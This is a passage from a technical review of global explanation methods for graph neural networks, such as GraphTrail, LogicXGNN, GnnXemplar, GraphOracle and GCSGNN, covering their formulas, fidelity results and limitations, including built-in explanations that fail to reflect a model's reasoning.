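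The best evidence that GLGExplainer describes the model, and not just the data, is that its formula reproduces one of the model's errors. The GNN for BAMultiShapes misclassified every training graph that contained all three motifs. GLGExplainer's formula assigns this combination to class 1, the incorrect class that the model predicted. A high-scoring graph could hardly have revealed this error. For class 0 of the same model, XGNN did not find any graph with a probability of at least 0.5.

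### GraphTrail: concepts without a local explainer

Armgaan, Dalmia and colleagues object in *GraphTrail* (NeurIPS 2024) that a local explainer considers one graph at a time and so misses global patterns. They also point out that each GLGExplainer concept is a cluster of pieces that may look quite different from one another. GraphTrail instead takes its concepts from the GNN's own computation.

After *L* layers, a node's vector depends only on what the node can receive in *L* steps, which forms a computation tree. The node is the root, and the children of each node in the tree are its neighbours in the graph, so nodes repeat when a path doubles back. In a nitro group on its own, the two-layer tree of either oxygen has that oxygen at the root, the nitrogen below it and both oxygens below the nitrogen. The two trees are identical, which is why the two oxygens had identical vectors in the worked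 example of the first section. The number of subgraphs can grow exponentially with the size of a graph, but there is only one tree per node, so every tree in the dataset can feasibly be considered as a possible concept.

GraphTrail ranks the trees by their Shapley values. This measure comes from game theory, where it divides a payout among players according to what each one contributes. For tree *i* out of *p*, it is

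$$\psi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(p-|S|-1)!}{p!}\left[V(S \cup \{i\}) - V(S)\right]$$

*V*(*S*) is the negative of the model's cross-entropy loss when its pooling step includes only the nodes whose trees are in the set *S*. Suppose there are two trees, *a* and *b*, and *V* is −0.69 with neither, −0.30 with *a* alone, −0.60 with *b* alone and −0.10 with both. Adding *a* improves *V* by 0.39 if *b* is absent and by 0.50 if *b* is present, so the Shapley value of *a* is the average, 0.445. The Shapley value of *b* is 0.145. Real datasets have too many sets of trees to try them all, so GraphTrail uses a sample of the sets.

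GraphTrail's last step, symbolic regression, searches for a formula over the highest-ranked trees. It starts from random short formulas, then repeatedly alters and recombines the better ones. A formula is better if it disagrees with the target model on fewer graphs, and longer formulas are penalised. To display the result, GraphTrail replaces each tree with the neighbourhood that most often produces it.

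GraphTrail's formulas reached a fidelity of 0.87 on BAMultiShapes, 0.82 on MUTAG, and 0.72 on both Mutagenicity and NCI1, a set of 4,110 molecules labelled by anticancer activity. With randomly chosen trees, they scored 0.54, 0.68, 0.55 and 0.54, so the ranking clearly helps. GLGExplainer scored 0.48, 0.74, 0.62 and 0.57, far below its published results on the two datasets that both papers used. On Mutagenicity, GraphTrail's formula included both nitro and amine (NH₂) groups attached to aromatic rings.

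GraphTrail achieved a perfect fidelity of 1.00 on BAMultiShapes when the target model was a graph attention network, a GNN that learns how much weight to give each neighbour. But that network was only 50% accurate on a dataset with two classes. It probably gave every graph the same label, in which case a rule that always gives that label would be perfectly faithful. Armgaan and colleagues also note that neither their formulas nor GLGExplainer's can count how often a concept occurs. If a model classifies a molecule as mutagenic only when it has two nitro groups, the rule "contains a nitro group" is wrong, and the formulas can't express "contains two nitro groups" unless a single concept happens to include both.

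### The grounding objection

A GraphTrail formula shows the reader subgraphs, but the fidelity figures above refer to computation trees, and different subgraphs can have the same trees. For example, every atom in a ring of carbon atoms with nothing attached has the same tree whether the ring has five atoms or six. Armgaan and colleagues acknowledge that swapping the subgraphs in a formula for others with the same trees would not change its fidelity.

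They had already found a similar problem in GLGExplainer. When they replaced each cluster with the subgraph nearest its prototype and searched the test graphs for that subgraph, fidelity fell from 0.48 to 0.00 on BAMultiShapes and from 0.62 to 0.53 on Mutagenicity. They did not report the equivalent test for GraphTrail.

Geng, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *LOGICXGNN*, which appeared at ICLR in 2026, turned this into a general objection. Earlier methods, they argue, optimise and measure fidelity in a "concept space" that users never see. What users get is the result of a further step, grounding, which links each concept to an actual subgraph, and nobody checks whether the formula still works after it. They propose to measure data-grounded fidelity instead:

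$$\text{Fid}_D = \frac{\sum_{G} w_{f(G)}\,\mathbb{1}\left[\hat{r}(G) = f(G)\right]}{\sum_{G} w_{f(G)}}$$

To find the rule's label $\hat{r}(G)$, a program searches the test graph for the subgraphs in the explanation and evaluates the formula for each class. If no formula is true, or more than one is, the graph counts as a disagreement. The weights *w* stop a large class from dominating the result.

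The two measures can give very different results for the ten invented molecules. Suppose the NO₂ and NH₂ clusters are sound, but the explanation illustrates them with subgraphs that occur in none of the ten molecules. Fidelity in concept space is still 80%. A reader who looks for the subgraphs finds none, so they call every molecule harmless and agree with the model on three out of ten. If the classes are weighted equally, the result is 50%, because the reader agrees with the model on all the molecules it calls harmless and none of the others.

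Geng and colleagues re-ran the two earlier methods and measured fidelity both ways. BBBP contains 2,050 molecules, labelled by whether they cross the blood–brain barrier, and IMDB contains 1,000 networks of actors who appeared together. All figures are percentages.

| Dataset | GLGExplainer, concepts | GLGExplainer, grounded | GraphTrail, concepts | GraphTrail, grounded | LogicXGNN, grounded | Accuracy of the GNN |
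|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAMultiShapes | 57.5 | 31.1 | 84.7 | 79.8 | 82.7 | 80.5 |
| Mutagenicity | 62.2 | 39.0 | 73.9 | 65.9 | 81.4 | 78.7 |
| NCI1 | 58.1 | 9.6 | 68.7 | 60.0 | 73.8 | 70.6 |
| BBBP | 52.5 | no rule | 97.2 | 50.0 | 85.3 | 80.9 |
| IMDB | 53.5 | 0.0 | 66.7 | 35.4 | 74.2 | 74.5 |

GraphTrail fell from 97.2% to exactly 50% on BBBP for the same reason as in the invented example. It produced a rule for only one class, and none of its subgraphs was chemically valid, so every molecule got the other label by default. GLGExplainer's subgraphs were valid, but it sometimes gave conflicting rules. On Mutagenicity, one of its subgraphs for one class was part of a subgraph for the other, so a molecule could satisfy both rules.

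The objection is right about what users receive, but it counts less against GraphTrail's basic approach. Geng and colleagues traced the invalid subgraphs to a bug in GraphTrail's published code, which attaches atom types to the wrong nodes when it converts trees to subgraphs. GraphTrail's authors acknowledged the bug, and a corrected version might regain some of the lost fidelity. On Mutagenicity, where 62% of the subgraphs were valid, fidelity fell by only eight points.

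### LogicXGNN: rules from neighbourhoods in the data

Geng and colleagues' own method, LogicXGNN, builds its concepts from neighbourhoods that occur in the training graphs. It describes each node by a code and a short string of bits. The code represents the shape of the node's neighbourhood, ignoring atom types, so neighbourhoods of the same shape get the same code. The bits are taken from the node's vector. To choose them, LogicXGNN fits a decision tree that predicts the target model's label from the graph's embedding. The tree compares only a few of the embedding's numbers with thresholds, and the bits record which of these thresholds the node's own vector reaches. A graph contains a concept if at least one of its nodes has that concept's code and bits.

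The thresholds come from averages over all the nodes in a graph, so they don't transfer perfectly to single nodes. Suppose the threshold is 0.5. A graph with node values of 0.2, 0.2 and 1.4 averages 0.6, which is above the threshold, while one with values of 0, 0 and 0.9 averages 0.3, which is below it. Yet each graph has one node above 0.5, which gets a 1. LogicXGNN therefore fits a second decision tree, which predicts the model's label from the full list of concepts present in a graph. Each path through this tree specifies that certain concepts are present or absent, and the paths that end in a class make up the rule for that class. Every graph follows exactly one path, so the rules can't conflict.

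A third set of decision trees does the grounding by learning which input features distinguish neighbourhoods with the same shape but different bits. For example, one concept in the BBBP rules requires either an oxygen atom at a certain position and at least one carbon–oxygen bond among four particular bonds, or no oxygen there, at least two carbon–oxygen bonds and no carbon–nitrogen bond. The user sees this condition and the five neighbourhoods that most often satisfy it.

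LogicXGNN had the highest grounded fidelity on all five datasets. It also explained a GNN trained on 203,088 Reddit discussion threads with 87% fidelity, while GLGExplainer and GraphTrail did not finish within the 12-hour limit. However, the comparison favours LogicXGNN in one respect, because Geng and colleagues looked for exact copies of the displayed subgraphs for the other two methods, but for LogicXGNN they also accepted any neighbourhood of the right shape that met the learned condition. This is defensible because the user sees the condition, but a user who relied only on the example neighbourhoods might reproduce the GNN's decisions less accurately.

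The last column of the table gives a more demanding standard, which is the fidelity the true labels would have if they were used as a rule. They would match the model exactly as often as the model is right. That is roughly 79% of the time on Mutagenicity, compared with 81% for LogicXGNN, and on IMDB the two are about equal. The rules may therefore capture the task and little that is specific to the model. NCI1 provides some evidence against this, since the rules matched the model on 73.8% of the graphs but matched the true labels on only 63.6%. Geng and colleagues also count it as a success that LogicXGNN recovered the true rule for BAMultiShapes, although their GNN misclassifies about a fifth of those graphs and so must be following some other rule. LogicXGNN fits its rules to training graphs that the model classifies correctly, so it is less likely to expose a systematic error like the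 one GLGExplainer found.

The rules can also be hard to read. The true rule for class 0 of BAMultiShapes fits in one short sentence. LogicXGNN's version, from a tree of depth five, has ten alternative clauses that refer to fourteen concepts. Recovering the full rule for class 1 required a depth of ten. Users can choose a shallower tree, but they lose fidelity.

### GnnXemplar: rules in words for single nodes

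All three methods need the same small subgraphs to recur across many graphs. That requirement fails in node classification, where the input is one large graph and the model labels each node, for instance by assigning topics to the papers in a citation network. Two papers almost never have identical neighbourhoods with identical text. *GNNXEMPLAR* (Armgaan, Jain and colleagues, 2025) instead looks for nodes to which the GNN gives similar vectors. The idea comes from exemplar theory in psychology, which holds that people categorise a new thing by comparing it with typical examples they remember.

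GnnXemplar first picks typical nodes, called exemplars. For each node, it lists the five other nodes of the same predicted class whose vectors are closest to its own. A node represents the nodes whose lists it appears on. The method picks the node that represents the most others, then keeps adding the node that represents the most nodes not yet represented, until the exemplars represent 95% of the training nodes. Finding the best set is NP-hard, but this greedy procedure is guaranteed to represent at least 63% as many nodes as the best set of the same size.

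A large language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, then writes a rule for each exemplar. It receives a sample of nodes that the exemplar represents and a sample of nodes that it doesn't. Each node comes with its features and the mix of predicted classes among its neighbours at each distance. The language model writes a short Python function to separate the two samples. A program tests the function and returns its mistakes, and the language model revises the function until it is 95% accurate or five rounds have passed. The language model also translates the function into English. For one citation network, the rule for "Reinforcement Learning" covers papers that mention terms such as "TD learning" or whose citations mostly lead to other papers in that class. A node belongs to a class if it satisfies the rule of any of that class's exemplars.

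The results cover eight datasets. Recall is the share of the nodes the GNN assigns to a class that the rule also assigns to that class.

| Dataset | Nodes | Fidelity | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAGCora | Computer science papers | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| Citeseer | Scientific papers | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| WikiCS | Wikipedia articles | 0.78 | 0.58 |
| ogbn-arxiv | Computer science papers | 0.84 | 0.67 |
| Amazon-ratings | Products | 0.82 | 0.80 |
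| Questions | Users of a question-and-answer site | 0.92 | 0.81 |
| Minesweeper | Cells of a game board | 0.86 | 0.96 |
| BA-Shapes | Nodes of a synthetic graph | 0.93 | 0.91 |

None of the other methods tested, including GLGExplainer and GNNInterpreter, exceeded a fidelity of 0.56 on any dataset, and several produced no usable rule. But they were designed for a different task, so Armgaan and colleagues had to adapt them by treating each node's neighbourhood as a separate graph. Fidelity can also be well above zero for a poor rule. On Citeseer, GNNInterpreter's rule had a recall of 1.00 and a fidelity of 0.50, as would a rule that accepts every node if half the test nodes belonged to the class. On WikiCS, GnnXemplar's rules missed 42% of the nodes that the GNN assigned to a class, but their fidelity was still 0.78 because they rarely accepted a node from outside the class.

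A form of the grounding objection applies here too, because fidelity is measured on the code, but the reader gets an English version that turns a condition such as "more than 80% of neighbours" into "predominantly". The rules are also partly circular, since they explain the GNN's label for one node by the labels it gives that node's neighbours.

One of GnnXemplar's rules revealed a fault in the GNN. On the site in the Questions dataset, both active and inactive users mostly connect with active users, but the rule for inactive users required at least half of their neighbours to be inactive. Armgaan and colleagues checked some of these neighbourhoods and found that the GNN was labelling the active neighbours of inactive users as inactive, so the rule matched the model's predictions but not the users' true labels.

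### Do people prefer text or subgraphs?

Armgaan and colleagues also asked 60 people whether they preferred explanations as text or as subgraphs. All had a background in computer science or engineering and knew at least the basics of machine learning, and some did research on graphs. In each of five questions, they saw both versions of an explanation of how a GNN identifies one class of nodes and said which conveyed the model's reasoning better. Subgraphs cannot show hundreds of node features, so the researchers left features out of the text as well.

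The participants chose text in 200 of the 300 comparisons, and 45 of the 60 chose it more often than not. Both results are statistically significant. On each question, a majority chose text, with splits from 36–24 to 43–17. Only the 36–24 split was not significant. It came from a question with a deliberately small and simple subgraph, which suggests that people were responding to the complexity of the pictures and did not simply favour text.

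The study measured which explanations participants preferred. It did not ask them to use an explanation to predict what the GNN would do, as Lv and Chen's study asked its students to do, so the text may have been easier to read without being more useful. Leaving out the features made the comparison fair, but participants therefore did not see the feature-based rules that GnnXemplar normally produces for text-rich data.

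### Different training, same rule

Even a rule with perfect fidelity describes only the finished model's decisions. For example, the toy model that counts nitro groups can learn the same cut-off from two different training sets. If the harmless molecules have one group and the mutagenic ones have two, the cut-off settles halfway between, at 1.5, after long training. If the harmless molecules have none and the mutagenic ones have three, it also settles at 1.5. The rule "mutagenic if there are at least two nitro groups" has 100% fidelity for both models. Yet only the first model was trained on molecules with one or two groups. A developer would want to know this, because the second model's decisions about such molecules are not based on any examples.

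These methods also expose faults in a GNN without showing what in training caused them. GLGExplainer's formula shows that the GNN misclassifies graphs with all three motifs. The likely reason is that such graphs are rare in the training data, but Azzolin and colleagues know this from the dataset, not from the formula. Armgaan and colleagues suggest, plausibly, that the GNN for Questions learned its faulty pattern because most users in the data are active, but the rule would be the same if the cause were something else. Testing such a guess would require changing the training data and retraining the GNN, and a rule cannot serve as training data unless someone first converts it into graphs.

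## Training the model and its global explanation together

The methods described so far are post-hoc, meaning they explain a GNN that has already been trained. Each adds a second procedure that may misrepresent the GNN. *A Comprehensive Survey on Self-Interpretable Neural Networks* (Ji, Sun et al., 2025) says that such methods often take a lot of computation and have difficulty capturing how a trained network processes its inputs. A third group of researchers therefore makes the explanation part of the model.

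*ProtGNN* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2021) is an early example. For each class, the model learns a few prototypes, which are points in the embedding space, and it classifies a graph by how similar the graph's embedding is to them. The argument for this design is that the GNN uses the prototypes to classify, so they cannot be an explanation invented afterwards. But researchers tested ProtGNN mainly on explanations of single predictions. Three later designs aim for a global explanation.

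### Global Interactive Pattern learning: patterns made of clusters

*Unveiling Global Interactive Patterns across Graphs* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for explaining predictions that depend on a graph's large-scale structure. Enzymes, for example, differ from other proteins partly in how their large parts fit together, which a subgraph of a few nodes can't show. The method, Global Interactive Pattern learning (GIP), shrinks each graph and compares the result with small patterns that it learns during training.

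To shrink a graph, a GCN computes a vector for every node, and a small network turns each vector into probabilities of belonging to each cluster. With these probabilities in a matrix *S* and the node vectors in *Z*, the coarsened graph is

$$A' = S^\top A\,S, \qquad X' = S^\top Z$$

If a graph consists of two triangles joined by one edge, and each triangle becomes a cluster, *A*′ has a 1 between the clusters and a 6 within each, because the formula counts internal edges twice. One loss term, $L_{clu}$, favours such divisions. It divides the number of edges leaving each cluster by the sum of the degrees of that cluster's nodes, then averages over clusters. The result is 1/7 for the two triangles, but 0.58 if one cluster contains only a corner that the joining edge doesn't touch. A balance term, $L_{bal}$, discourages putting every node in the same cluster.

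Each class has a fixed number of patterns, which are small graphs with adjustable node vectors. Another small network computes the edges from these vectors. GIP measures the similarity between a pattern and a coarsened graph by counting the walks they have in common, with more weight on walks whose end nodes have similar vectors. A final layer turns the similarities into class probabilities. The whole system trains on

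$$L = L_{CE} + \beta_1(\alpha_1 L_{clu} + \alpha_2 L_{bal}) + \beta_2(\alpha_3 L_{mul} + \alpha_4 L_{div})$$

$L_{CE}$ is the cross-entropy loss. $L_{mul}$ pulls each graph towards the patterns of its own class and away from those of other classes, $L_{div}$ penalises patterns within a class that are too similar, and the Greek letters are weights.

The user sees a few small graphs per class in which every node stands for a cluster. Wang, Liu and colleagues built the GraphCycle dataset from random communities connected either in a ring or in some other way, and GIP's patterns for the ring class are rings. Its patterns for enzymes have more and longer loops than those for other proteins, which agrees with the biology. The shapes are readable, but the nodes are harder to interpret because their vectors come from the GCN's internal representation and don't identify an atom or an amino acid.

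The table gives percentages. The explanation score is the confidence with which a trained GNN assigns an explanation to the intended class.

| Dataset | GIP accuracy | GCN accuracy | GIP explanation score | ProtGNN explanation score | XGNN explanation score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MUTAG | 92.1 | 74.3 | 91.2 | 69.7 | 79.4 |
| ENZYMES | 60.8 | 57.8 | 86.4 | 86.5 | 85.5 |
| PROTEINS | 79.8 | 79.1 | 85.8 | 67.3 | 72.4 |
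| COLLAB | 77.7 | 72.4 | 85.3 | 78.5 | 82.9 |
| GraphCycle | 82.5 | 81.2 | 93.5 | 80.5 | 83.8 |

GIP is no less accurate than a plain GCN. The explanation scores are weaker evidence, since a graph can score highly without showing what the model relies on. On GraphCycle, Wang, Liu and colleagues also measured how closely the explanations resembled the true shapes, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. GIP scored 0.893, ProtGNN 0.636 and XGNN 0.573. This test favours GIP, because it measures resemblance with the same kind of walk-counting that GIP trains on. GIP also mislabels more than one graph in six, which is odd for a model with nearly the right ring pattern. Perhaps the coarsening step often loses the ring.

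### GraphOracle: a ranking of subgraphs for each class

Liu, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Faithful Class-level Self-explainability in Graph Neural Networks by Subgraph Dependencies*, use real pieces of the data instead. Their model, GraphOracle, collects subgraphs by taking random walks of nine or ten steps from well-connected nodes. The same GNN then computes an embedding *z* for every subgraph and every whole graph. The "dependency" of graph *G* on subgraph *s* is

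$$\psi(G, s) = \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert z_G - z_s\rVert^2}{2\theta^2}\right)$$

With θ = 1, a squared distance of 0.5 gives a dependency of 0.78, and a squared distance of 6 gives 0.05. This measures whether the embeddings are close, and doesn't check whether the graph contains the subgraph. GraphOracle represents each graph by the list of its dependencies on all the subgraphs, and fully connected layers turn the list into class scores. Training minimises

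$$L = \lambda L_{clas} + (1-\lambda) L_{reg}$$

$L_{clas}$ is the classification loss. $L_{reg}$ is the entropy of the class probabilities that the model gives to the subgraphs themselves, so it is low when each subgraph clearly indicates one class. The entropy is 0.69 for a subgraph with probabilities of 50% and 50%, and 0.20 for one with 95% and 5%. Liu and colleagues set λ between 0.85 and 0.99.

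The weights in the last layer give a ranking of the subgraphs for each class. In MUTAG, the top subgraph for the mutagenic class contains a nitro group, and the top subgraph for the other class is a carbon chain without one. In BA-Motif, the house and the five-node cycle are each among the top four subgraphs for their class.

GraphOracle's test accuracy on MUTAG was 91.0%, compared with 88.0% for a graph isomorphism network (GIN), a standard GNN of the type GraphOracle builds on. The test set has about 20 molecules, so this difference is less than one molecule. On the larger Mutagenicity dataset, GraphOracle was less accurate than the GIN, at 76.1% versus 81.9%.

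To test the explanations, Liu and colleagues masked the dependencies on the quarter of subgraphs that the model ranked most important for telling the classes apart. This lowered the average probability of the true class by 32.4 percentage points on MUTAG and 20.8 points on Mutagenicity. Keeping only that quarter lowered it by 0.2 points on MUTAG and 0.01 points on Mutagenicity, so the selected subgraphs carry nearly all the information the model uses.

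### GCFExplainer: global counterfactuals after training

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would flip the prediction. *Global Counterfactual Explainer for Graph Neural Networks* (Huang, Kosan and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of formaldehyde, which a GNN classifies as mutagenic. Replacing one hydrogen atom with a hydroxyl group (OH) produces formic acid, which the GNN classifies as non-mutagenic.

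A global counterfactual should work for many graphs. Huang and colleagues' post-hoc method, GCFExplainer, looks for a small set $\mathbb{C}$ of graphs in the desired class that are close to as many graphs as possible in the undesired class, $\mathbb{G}$. It maximises

$$\text{coverage}(\mathbb{C}) = \frac{\left|\{G \in \mathbb{G} : \min_{C \in \mathbb{C}} d(G, C) \leq \theta\}\right|}{|\mathbb{G}|}$$

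The distance *d* is the smallest number of edits that turns one graph into the other, divided by the total number of nodes and edges in both. An edit adds or removes a node or an edge, or changes a node's label. Two molecules with 20 atoms and 20 bonds each count as close at θ = 0.1 if at most eight edits separate them.

GCFExplainer searches by taking a random walk on a map in which every point is a graph and every link is one edit. The walk is more likely to move to graphs that the GNN is likely to put in the desired class, that are close to many inputs, and that have already been visited often. Favoring often-visited graphs makes the walk settle on a few representative graphs in each region. About one step in ten jumps back to an input graph, usually one with few counterfactuals nearby. After 50,000 steps, the method takes the most visited counterfactuals and repeatedly picks the one that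 adds the most coverage.

Ten such graphs covered 37.1% of the mutagenic molecules in Mutagenicity, compared with 32.0% for the best summary of local counterfactuals. On AIDS, a set of molecules labelled by activity against HIV, coverage was 14.7% compared with 9.0%. One of the AIDS counterfactuals contained an aldehyde group and was within four edits of four inactive molecules, all ketones or ethers. Local methods had suggested deleting different bonds in each of the four, with no obvious common principle. *COMRECGC* (2025) extends the random walk to several walkers at once to look for changes that many graphs share.

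### GCSGNN: learning the changes with the classifier

Zheng, He and Li (2026), in *Towards Global Counterfactual-Based Self-Explainable Graph Neural Networks*, move the search into training. Their model, GCSGNN, has an encoder that computes a graph's embedding, a predictor that classifies it, and a decoder that turns an embedding back into a graph. It also learns *k* edits, each of which overwrites the same few numbers in any embedding *h*:

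$$\hat{h}^{\,i} = (I - M_i M_i^\top)\,h + M_i s_i$$

The matrix $M_i$ selects the positions and $s_i$ contains the new values. If an edit sets the second and fourth numbers to −1.0 and 0.1, it changes (0.2, 1.5, −0.3, 0.8) to (0.2, −1.0, −0.3, 0.1). The training loss is

$$L = \alpha L_g + \beta L_c + \gamma L_r + \delta L_e + L_m + L_i$$

$L_g$ penalises wrong labels, $L_c$ penalises edits that fail to move undesired graphs into the desired class, and $L_r$ penalises errors in reconstructing graphs. $L_e$ keeps the new values close to those of real graphs in the desired class. The remaining two terms make each edit select definite positions and keep the edits different from one another.

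The global explanation is therefore a list of positions and values that nobody can read directly. Users see pairs of graphs, before and after an edit, and must infer the change that the pairs have in common. Zheng and colleagues show this with handwritten digits converted to graphs of pixels. One edit turns wide zeros into ones by adding a vertical stroke and fading the loop, while another removes the loop from narrow zeros.

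In the table, the size of the change is the squared difference between the original and the new graph's features and edges.

| Dataset | GCSGNN coverage | GCSGNN size of change | GCFExplainer coverage | GCFExplainer size of change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIDS | 80.3% | 16.3 | 2.8% | 8.1 |
| BZR_MD (molecules) | 93.7% | 15.1 | 10.6% | 5.9 |
| MUTAG | 99.8% | 14.2 | 34.5% | 8.8 |
| MNIST (digits) | 97.8% | 42.6 | over 72 hours | – |

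These figures overstate GCSGNN's advantage. Coverage here has no distance limit, so a method that replaced every molecule with the same harmless one would score 100%. GCSGNN also changes the molecules much more than GCFExplainer does. In addition, GCFExplainer had to explain a trained GCSGNN, whose loss had already made its predictions respond to GCSGNN's own edits. The results table omits classification accuracy, so it doesn't show whether joint training makes the classifier less accurate.

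A fairer comparison is with a version of GCSGNN that learned its edits only after the classifier had finished training. This version lost more coverage than any other variant, which supports joint training as a way to get a model whose predictions are easy to flip with shared edits. The result doesn't establish that the edits describe an ordinary GNN better than a post-hoc method would.

### A different model from the one in use

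A laboratory that already screens molecules with a GNN can't train GraphOracle on the same data to find out what that GNN has learned. On Mutagenicity, the GIN was 81.9% accurate and GraphOracle was 76.1% accurate, so they disagreed on at least 5.8% of the test molecules. If they never misclassified the same molecule, they disagreed on 42%.

Supporters of joint training can reply that the laboratory should use the self-explaining model instead, and at least one benchmark of explanation methods recommends training the model and its explanation together. This is reasonable for a developer who is free to replace the model and can accept any loss of accuracy, but it doesn't help someone who has to audit a model already in use. Graph distribution matching follows the target model's training without altering it.

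### Built-in explanations that mislead

A more serious problem is that an explanation can be part of the computation without revealing the reason for the prediction. *GNN Explanations That Do Not Explain and How to Find Them* (Azzolin, Teso and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in which the label depends on whether a graph has more blue nodes than red ones. Every graph also has one irrelevant green node and one irrelevant violet node. The first part of a self-explaining GNN can count the red and blue nodes, then pass on the violet node if there are more blue nodes and the green node otherwise. The second part predicts the label from the colour of the node it receives. The model is always right, but its explanation never includes a red or blue node. Azzolin, Teso and colleagues proved that five published designs can achieve the best possible accuracy in this way, and found that such explanations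 also arise even when no one deliberately induces them.

Their proof concerns local explanations, but GIP may have a similar weakness. Its GCN processes every node before the pattern matching starts, so it could compute the label and encode it in the cluster vectors. The ring patterns on GraphCycle are some evidence that this didn't happen there.

A model's predictions can also depend little on its prototypes. Liu and colleagues applied their masking test to ProtGNN and to PGIB, another network with prototypes for each class. On MUTAG, masking the top quarter of prototypes lowered the probability of the true class by only 1.4 percentage points for ProtGNN and 0.3 for PGIB. PGIB's classifier relies mostly on its other input, an embedding of a subgraph chosen separately for each input graph.

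GraphOracle's ranking can be misread because it treats each weight in the last layer as the importance of one subgraph. On most datasets, the model works best with two fully connected layers, and the first mixes the subgraphs' values. Suppose the two subgraphs are a nitro group and a carbon ring, and the first layer swaps their values. A last layer with weights of 0 and 1 would then seem to rely on the ring when it relies on the nitro group. The masking results suggest that the ranking finds useful subgraphs overall, but they don't confirm the order in which it places them.

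*How Faithful are Self-Explainable GNNs?* (Christiansen, Villadsen et al., 2023) compared built-in explanations with random subgraphs of the same size. One prototype network classified the BA-Motif graphs perfectly, but removing its explanations made only 1% of its predictions wrong, while removing random subgraphs made 50% wrong. Results for other models and datasets were better, but no model was consistently faithful.

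Christiansen and colleagues partly defend these networks, arguing that they are faithful to their prototypes by construction. Error enters when the method converts a prototype into a subgraph that a person can read, because the conversion is inexact. This problem resembles the grounding objection to logical rules. GIP avoids the conversion by learning patterns that are already graphs, although their node vectors still need interpreting.

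*Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It* (Tai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a repair for models that give a different explanation when rerun on their own explanation. Weakening some edges changes the messages that reach the others, which changes their scores. Edges that matter mostly keep their scores, so the method reduces the score of any edge whose score changes. With the method's strength set to 1, an edge whose score drops from 0.9 to 0.3 ends up with 0.9 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.36. This improved explanations on the benchmarks and added 4–6% to the running time. However, it can't expose a model that consistently highlights the green and violet nodes.

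*Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* (2025) attributes part of the problem to the goal of finding the smallest subgraph that determines the class. The smallest explanation can omit a second part that would be enough on its own to determine the class, as in the nitro example of the first section. The paper proposes combining a self-explaining GNN with a second channel that learns simple rules, and letting the model adjust how much it uses each.

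### Explaining during training and explaining the course of training

All three designs produce their explanation during training, but the explanation describes the finished model. GIP's patterns change at every training step, and the user sees only the last version. If the model relied on carbon rings for the first hundred passes through the data and then switched to nitro groups, the final patterns could show nitro groups alone. GraphOracle's ranking and GCSGNN's edits have the same limitation. A developer could save the explanation after every step, but the saved versions would show how the self-explaining model learned, and a plain GNN might have learned in a different order.

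These explanations are also hard to use as training data for another model. GIP's patterns have internal vectors in place of a molecule's atoms, and GCSGNN's edits aren't graphs. GraphOracle's subgraphs are real fragments and could in principle serve as training examples, but its loss selects them for separating the classes in the finished model and doesn't measure what a new GNN would learn from them.

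## Finding a few graphs that would train a similar model

Nian and colleagues judge a global explanation by whether it can serve as training data. They reason that if a few graphs contain the patterns that dominated a GNN's training, a new GNN trained only on those graphs should behave much like the original. The explanation is a few "interpretive graphs" per class, and the new GNN, called the surrogate model, has the same architecture as the original (the target model). The whole training set would also pass this test without explaining anything, so the interpretive graphs must be few and small enough to read.

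Graph distribution matching (GDM) adjusts the interpretive graphs while the target model trains. The first version of the work, *In-Process Global Interpretation for Graph Learning via Distribution Matching* (Nian, Jin and Lin, 2023), used the term "in-process" to distinguish GDM from methods that begin after training has finished.

### What a user and a developer can see

A user of a published GNN can study only the finished model, while its developer also has the training graphs and can save the parameters after every training step. The developer can therefore investigate which patterns drove the training, and may want to do so before deciding whether to collect more data. Nian and colleagues argue that XGNN, GNNInterpreter and GLGExplainer are all designed from the user's perspective and don't use the information that only a developer has.

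The division is not strict, because GNNInterpreter also needs the training graphs. But none of the three methods uses the intermediate models between the randomly initialized GNN and the trained one.

GDM runs alongside normal training without affecting it, so a developer could publish the interpretive graphs with the model. Users could then check whether the patterns the model learned suit their purpose. Nian and colleagues say that publishing the graphs would not leak the training data, but they report no test of this. Each interpretive graph starts out as a piece of a real training graph, so a company with confidential molecules shouldn't rely on that claim.

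### From the last training step to all of them

Nian and colleagues write the older approach as

$$\min_{S}\; L\left(\Phi^*(S),\, y_c\right)$$

where *S* is the set of interpretive graphs, Φ* is the finished model, $y_c$ is the class, and *L* is the loss for predicting that class. With the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the class probability, this is XGNN's search for the highest-scoring graph in different notation. Their own problem is

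$$\min_{S}\; \mathbb{E}_{t \sim \mathcal{T}}\left[L\left(\Phi_t(S),\, y_c\right)\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \Phi_t = \text{opt-alg}\left(L_{CE}(\Phi_{t-1}),\, \varsigma\right)$$

Here 𝔼 is the average over all training steps, and $\Phi_t$ is the model at step *t*. Under the condition on the right, each model comes from the previous one after ς updates of ordinary training on the real data.

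The two problems can prefer different graphs. Suppose the model gives two candidate graphs these probabilities of being mutagenic at three points in training:

| Graph | Start | Middle | End | Loss at the end | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.105 | 0.436 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.163 | 0.339 |

The older problem selects A, which the finished model scores higher. The new one selects B, which the model learned to recognise sooner.

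Neither problem includes a surrogate model. A direct search would train a surrogate on the current interpretive graphs, measure how far it differs from the target model, change the graphs to reduce the difference, and repeat. Zhao and Bilen (2021) explain in *Dataset Condensation with Distribution Matching* why such nested searches take so much computation. Researchers in their field make small synthetic image sets for training networks, and one earlier method needed 500,000 epochs of network updates to produce 50 images per class. GDM avoids this computation by never training a surrogate during the search. Its objective doesn't guarantee that the graphs will train a similar model, so that has to be tested afterwards.

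### Matching average embeddings

GDM treats the GNN as two parts, a feature extractor $f_\theta$ that turns a graph into its embedding and a classifier $h_\psi$ that turns the embedding into a class. Nian and colleagues argue that the extractor contains most of what the model has learned, because the classifier is comparatively simple. They therefore replace the classification loss with one that compares embeddings, which they take from Zhao and Bilen:

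$$L_{DM} = \left\lVert \bar{f}_t(\mathcal{G}_c) - \bar{f}_t(S_c) \right\rVert^2$$

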